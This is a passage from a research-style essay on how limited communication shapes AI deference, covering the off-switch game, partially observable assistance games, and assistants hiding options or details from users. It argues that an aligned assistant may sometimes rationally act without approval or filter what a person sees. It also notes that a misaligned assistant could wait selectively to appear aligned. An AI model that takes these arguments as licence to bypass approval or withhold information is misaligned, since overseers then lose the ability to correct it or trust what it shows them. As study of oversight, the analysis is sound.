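Two differences help reconcile these results. The tenfold saving was relative to a system that never updated its questions, while Oh and colleagues updated the model during training in both conditions. Their algorithm also favoured pairs whose answers the model already rated very differently. If those ratings were accurate, the judge's choice was easy to predict and carried little information. Asking about pairs on which predictions disagree avoids this problem.

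Chosen pairs did help in one respect, by keeping a small Gemma model's accuracy on standard tests almost unchanged. With random pairs, it fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, because some training runs went badly wrong.

### Stating principles

A written principle can replace many labels if it settles many cases. Suppose an agent must learn 100 objectives of 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total. A rater who is right 75 percent of the time would have to make at least 5,300 comparisons to supply them. If a 50-bit principle settles 60 of the objectives, the other 40 require 400 bits, or at least 2,100 comparisons.

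Nayebi similarly recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead of trying to specify all human values. But how much communication a principle saves depends on whether the agent applies it as its author intended, and Nayebi does not measure how often that happens. "Respect the customer's privacy" may settle dozens of cases for one reader and leave another unsure whether to mention the customer's name.

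### Explaining what was wrong

Comments can carry far more information than comparisons. If a report has ten paragraphs and each could have any of eight faults, a comment that correctly identifies one fault in one paragraph carries up to $\log_2 80$, or 6.3 bits. Conveying as much would take at least 33 comparisons at 0.189 bits each. Song and colleagues place comments between simple ratings, which carry little information, and full demonstrations, which carry a lot but are expensive to collect.

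Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, tested a system that improves a prompt using comparisons and written comments. A language model proposes a new version, an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and explains the result, and the model uses all the explanations to write the next version. The table shows scores for the AI model Qwen3-8B after three kinds of training, each with the same number of trial runs. GRPO uses numerical rewards to change the model itself, and MIPROv2 uses scores to search for better instructions and examples.

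| Task | GRPO | MIPROv2 | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 43.3 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Following instructions | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.8 |
| Checking claims | 38.7 | 47.3 | 60.0 |
| Protecting privacy when delegating | 86.7 | 81.6 | 90.9 |

The gap between Feedback Descent and GRPO overstates the value of comments, because Feedback Descent also edits the prompt instead of the model. MIPROv2 is a fairer comparison, and Feedback Descent beats it by 2.6 to 12.7 points. The comments may have been more reliable than a busy person's remarks, because they came from automated evaluators that could check which requirements each answer had met.

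A model also has to retain what it learns from comments. Song and colleagues found that ordinary training on conversations with feedback improved a model's second attempts but barely changed its first ones. They instead let the model revise its answer after a critique, then trained it to produce the better answer without the critique. In a related method, the model learned to predict the critique. Both methods improved first attempts at puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

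Richer feedback can also do more damage when it is wrong. A mistaken comment may lead the agent to delete a specific correct sentence, whereas a mistaken vote is only one weak signal among many. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. A perfectly aligned agent should instead treat a comment as evidence about what its principal wants and check it against what it already knows.

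## Why an aligned agent may defer less when messages are limited

The simplest feedback a principal can give is to stop the agent before it acts. If waiting for approval has no downside, a perfectly aligned agent should always wait when the principal is rational and knows everything the agent knows. But when each knows something the other does not, and they can say little to each other, their best plan may still be for the agent to act without waiting in some cases.

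### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an assistant that is considering one action, such as booking a flight. The person knows the action's value to them, $U$, but the assistant has only a prior over it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the assistant off. The person and the assistant always receive the same payoff.

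Suppose the assistant thinks the booking is worth 4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1.5 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because a rational person will stop the booking whenever it is a bad one. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

$$\min\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}.$$

The gain from deferring is never negative, and is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. It exists because the person's decision depends on $U$, so a power cut that stopped the assistant at random would not improve its decisions.

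The argument is weaker if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They assume that a person who sometimes errs allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ now means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that an assistant whose belief about $U$ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, should wait only if

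$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\mu=1$, the assistant should wait if $\sigma=2$, because the limit is then 2. If it learns more about what the person wants and $\sigma$ falls to 1 while $\mu$ stays the same, the limit drops to 0.5 and it should act. An assistant that understands the person better may therefore defer less, even in this simple game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

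### When each side knows something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) still assume that the person is rational and that waiting carries no penalty, but they give each side private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

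| Person's system | Payoff from running old-style code | Payoff from running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 weighs a gain of 3 against a loss of 5 from a crash and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 weighs a gain of 5 against a loss of 1 and agrees. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

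Now suppose the assistant runs old-style code at once and waits only with new-style code. The person answers as before, but the old-style code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The average payoff rises to $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does better. The assistant runs old-style code without waiting because the person, who can't tell the two kinds of code apart, would have refused it on version 1.0, where it was good for them.

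Under this plan, waiting signals to the person that the code is new-style, which Garber and colleagues call implicit communication. The plan works here even if the person doesn't understand the signal, because their answers would be the same.

The problem would disappear if the assistant could send one bit telling the person which kind of code it had. The assistant could then always wait, the person would approve only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be 2. The pair would also earn 2 if the person could tell the assistant the version and the assistant then decided alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can make every decision without loss.

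Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example there are three systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the full number, the assistant should run one kind of code without waiting, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information also raises the payoff from always waiting, to 7/6, but it helps the other plan more.

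### How one more word can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues then let the two sides exchange messages before the assistant acts. As in any team, a larger vocabulary never lowers the best payoff they can achieve, but it can make the assistant wait less often.

The example originally used to prove this needs a small correction. With its payoffs, an assistant that has two words and always waits can do as well as one that sometimes acts alone, so the plan presented as optimal is only tied for best. The table below changes one column to break the tie. The assistant knows which of three scripts it has, the person knows which of four computers the script will run on, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

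| Person's computer | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With only one word, the assistant can't describe the script. It should always wait, and the person should approve only on computer 4, which gives an average of $30/12=2.5$. Running script Z without waiting would lower this to $29/12$.

If the assistant has two words, it should use them to distinguish X from Y, because confusing those two does the most harm. The person then approves X on computers 1 and 4, and Y on computers 2 and 4. This leaves no word for Z. If the assistant sends the word for Y and waits for approval to run Z, the person will approve it on computers 2 and 4, and Z's payoffs will add up to 8. If the assistant runs Z at once, they add up to 9. The best plan is therefore to run Z without asking, which gives an average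 payoff of $39/12=3.25$.

With three words, every script has a name, the assistant should always wait again, and the average is $43/12$, or about 3.58.

| Words available | Best average payoff | How often the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.25 | 67% |
| 3 | 3.58 | 100% |

Each added word raises the payoff, but deference falls before it recovers. The fall can be much larger than this. Garber and colleagues show that the scripts with their own words can be made as rare as one likes, if the stakes for those scripts grow to match. One extra word then takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. In another of their examples, taking words away from the person makes the assistant wait less. A company that judged its assistant by how often it waited could easily mistake the effect of a new message format for a change in the assistant's goals.

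### Hiding options to convey information

An assistant that can't tell a person what it knows may also try to convey it by choosing what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that restrict what a person sees. It defines an action as interfering if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same payoff, but would give the person strictly more information.

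In one of their examples, a person asks an assistant to list the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It can't send a message, but it can leave versions off the list. If there are four versions and only one is compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds 25 percent of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, the person always succeeds, even without suspecting that the list is incomplete.

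Whether hiding versions counts as withholding information depends on what the person knows about the assistant. If the person knows that it hides the incompatible versions, the short list shows which ones are compatible, which the full list does not, but a person who thinks it may be hiding versions at random learns less from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan in which the assistant's rule as a whole does not interfere with what the person observes, even if some individual actions under that rule do.

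Emmons and colleagues also prove that an aligned assistant with an optimal partner never needs to interfere if it has no private information or can send unlimited free messages. They expect the problem to arise even with assistants that can write text, because real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Hiding options can also prevent the person from using information they have. Suppose there are five products, each with two qualities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The assistant sees only the second quality and hides the products that score lowest on it. The person sees only the first quality and picks the remaining product that scores highest on it.

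| Products hidden | Average value of the person's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.333 |

If the assistant hides four products, it makes the choice alone, which is no better than leaving the choice to the person. Hiding two or three combines some of what each of them knows. If the assistant could report the second quality of every product, the average would be 1.477, so hiding recovers a little over half of what is lost when it can't. Emmons and colleagues simulated this kind of game with people who make errors. Hiding was more beneficial when the assistant had more private information, and any hiding made the result worse when it had none.

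### Hiding details to prevent mistakes

Emmons and colleagues describe a different reason for hiding information, which applies even if the person could read everything the assistant knows. For example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual states which setting is better and by how much. A short summary states only which is better, so its reader expects a difference of 4.

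A reader who sees a difference of $g$ between the settings picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/\beta})$. With $\beta=1$, readers of the summary are right 98 percent of the time and earn 3.93 on average. Readers of the manual are almost always right when the difference is 7, but are right only 73 percent of the time when it is 1, and they earn 3.86 on average. An assistant that wants the best for this reader should therefore show the summary.

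The manual does worse because it reveals when little is at stake, and the reader is then careless. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the result to a long manual being easier to misread, but length plays no part in the formula. The advice can reverse when readers make more mistakes. With $\beta=3$, the manual earns 3.48 and the summary earns 3.17, because knowing that 7 is at stake now prevents more loss than the carelessness causes. An assistant that hides details for someone's own good therefore needs to know how, and how often, that person makes mistakes.

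A better channel removes the reason for hiding in the software example but not in this one, where the summary is better because it conveys less.

In a third case, the assistant alters the options a person sees to learn which kind the person prefers. This helps only if the person always picks their favourite of the options shown, and it is unnecessary if the person can state a preference. Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's rule can still form accurate beliefs. A person who doesn't know the rule may still be misled.

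### How much depends on the assumptions

These results describe the best joint plan for two parties who know the rules, have exactly the same payoff, and can work out what to do. The file example shows how much each assumption matters.

Suppose the assistant misidentifies its code with probability $e$. Running apparently old-style code without waiting earns $1.75-2e$ on average, while always waiting earns 1, so acting alone is better as long as the error rate is below 37.5 percent. But if a crash loses 50 instead of 5, always waiting is better once the error rate exceeds 5.7 percent. Waiting protects the person from the assistant's errors, a benefit the models leave out because they assume that the assistant reads its own evidence correctly.

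The payoff function that both sides maximize may also omit something the person wants, as Garber and colleagues point out. If the person dislikes being bypassed, and each unapproved run lowers their payoff by $v$, the plan yields $1.75-v/2$. Always waiting is then better when $v$ is above 1.5.

Trained systems do not necessarily find the best plan either. Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard in their game. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did not help its simulated user at all. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), however, gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly can learn nearly optimal behaviour. Until systems use similar methods, an assistant that acts without waiting may be doing so only because it learned badly.

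The assumption that both sides know the rules matters most in the model from Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026). A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so they expect an average gain of 49 and would approve. The robot can see that the shelf is damaged, but asking lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats a question as routine and approves anyway, asking is pointless, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

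If the operator and the robot both know that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, the operator will stop it when it asks. Even allowing for a 50 percent chance that the operator doesn't mind the damage, this understanding is worth $0.3\times(0.5\times840-100)=96$ per proposal on average. The robot in the model has no way to decline the job itself, though a real robot usually would. Still, the harm comes from how the operator interprets the question, not from the robot's goals. An assistant that asks about everything would cause the same problem by teaching its user to approve without thinking.

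### Replies and extensions

Uncertainty about what a person wants may not be enough to make an assistant defer, even in the original game. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that the person's decision would reveal what the person really prefers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an assistant never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but that with a less rational person, it leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference also depends on where else the assistant can learn the same thing, since a person's decision is worth waiting for only if it adds information.

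Agrawal and colleagues show that agents who would each defer when working alone may not defer when working together. Individual deference is enough to make the group defer if the value of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate values, but it may not be enough if the values combine in another way.

Other researchers require deference instead of hoping that shared goals will produce it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference above the task, and proves that such an agent defers in Garber and colleagues' game.

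In the file example, an assistant that always waits earns 1 instead of 1.75. That is a modest loss in exchange for protection against an assistant that might be mistaken or misaligned, and the pair can avoid it if the assistant has one bit to describe its code.

### What an observer could conclude

The assistant in the file example runs code without permission half the time, while an assistant that cared only about running code would do so every time. Suppose an observer who can't see which code the assistant had initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it cares only about running code. One unapproved run raises that probability to 18 percent, and five in a row raise it to 78 percent.

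An observer who can see the code learns much more. Both assistants run old-style code without waiting, so those runs are no evidence of alignment or misalignment. Only the misaligned one runs new-style code without waiting, so a single such run is conclusive. A record of what the assistant knew when it acted is therefore better evidence than a count of how often it waited. A misaligned assistant could still wait in the right cases to seem aligned, so waiting in those cases is weaker evidence than failing to wait.

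Hidden information is harder to interpret. If an assistant filters a list because it has no other way to convey what it knows, it should stop once it can explain itself freely. If it keeps filtering, it may be protecting the person from mistakes or pursuing some purpose of its own, and the filtered list looks the same in both cases. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to hide information for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest that they say when they do so and let users override it. In the software example, this would take one line saying that three incompatible versions are hidden, with an option to show them.
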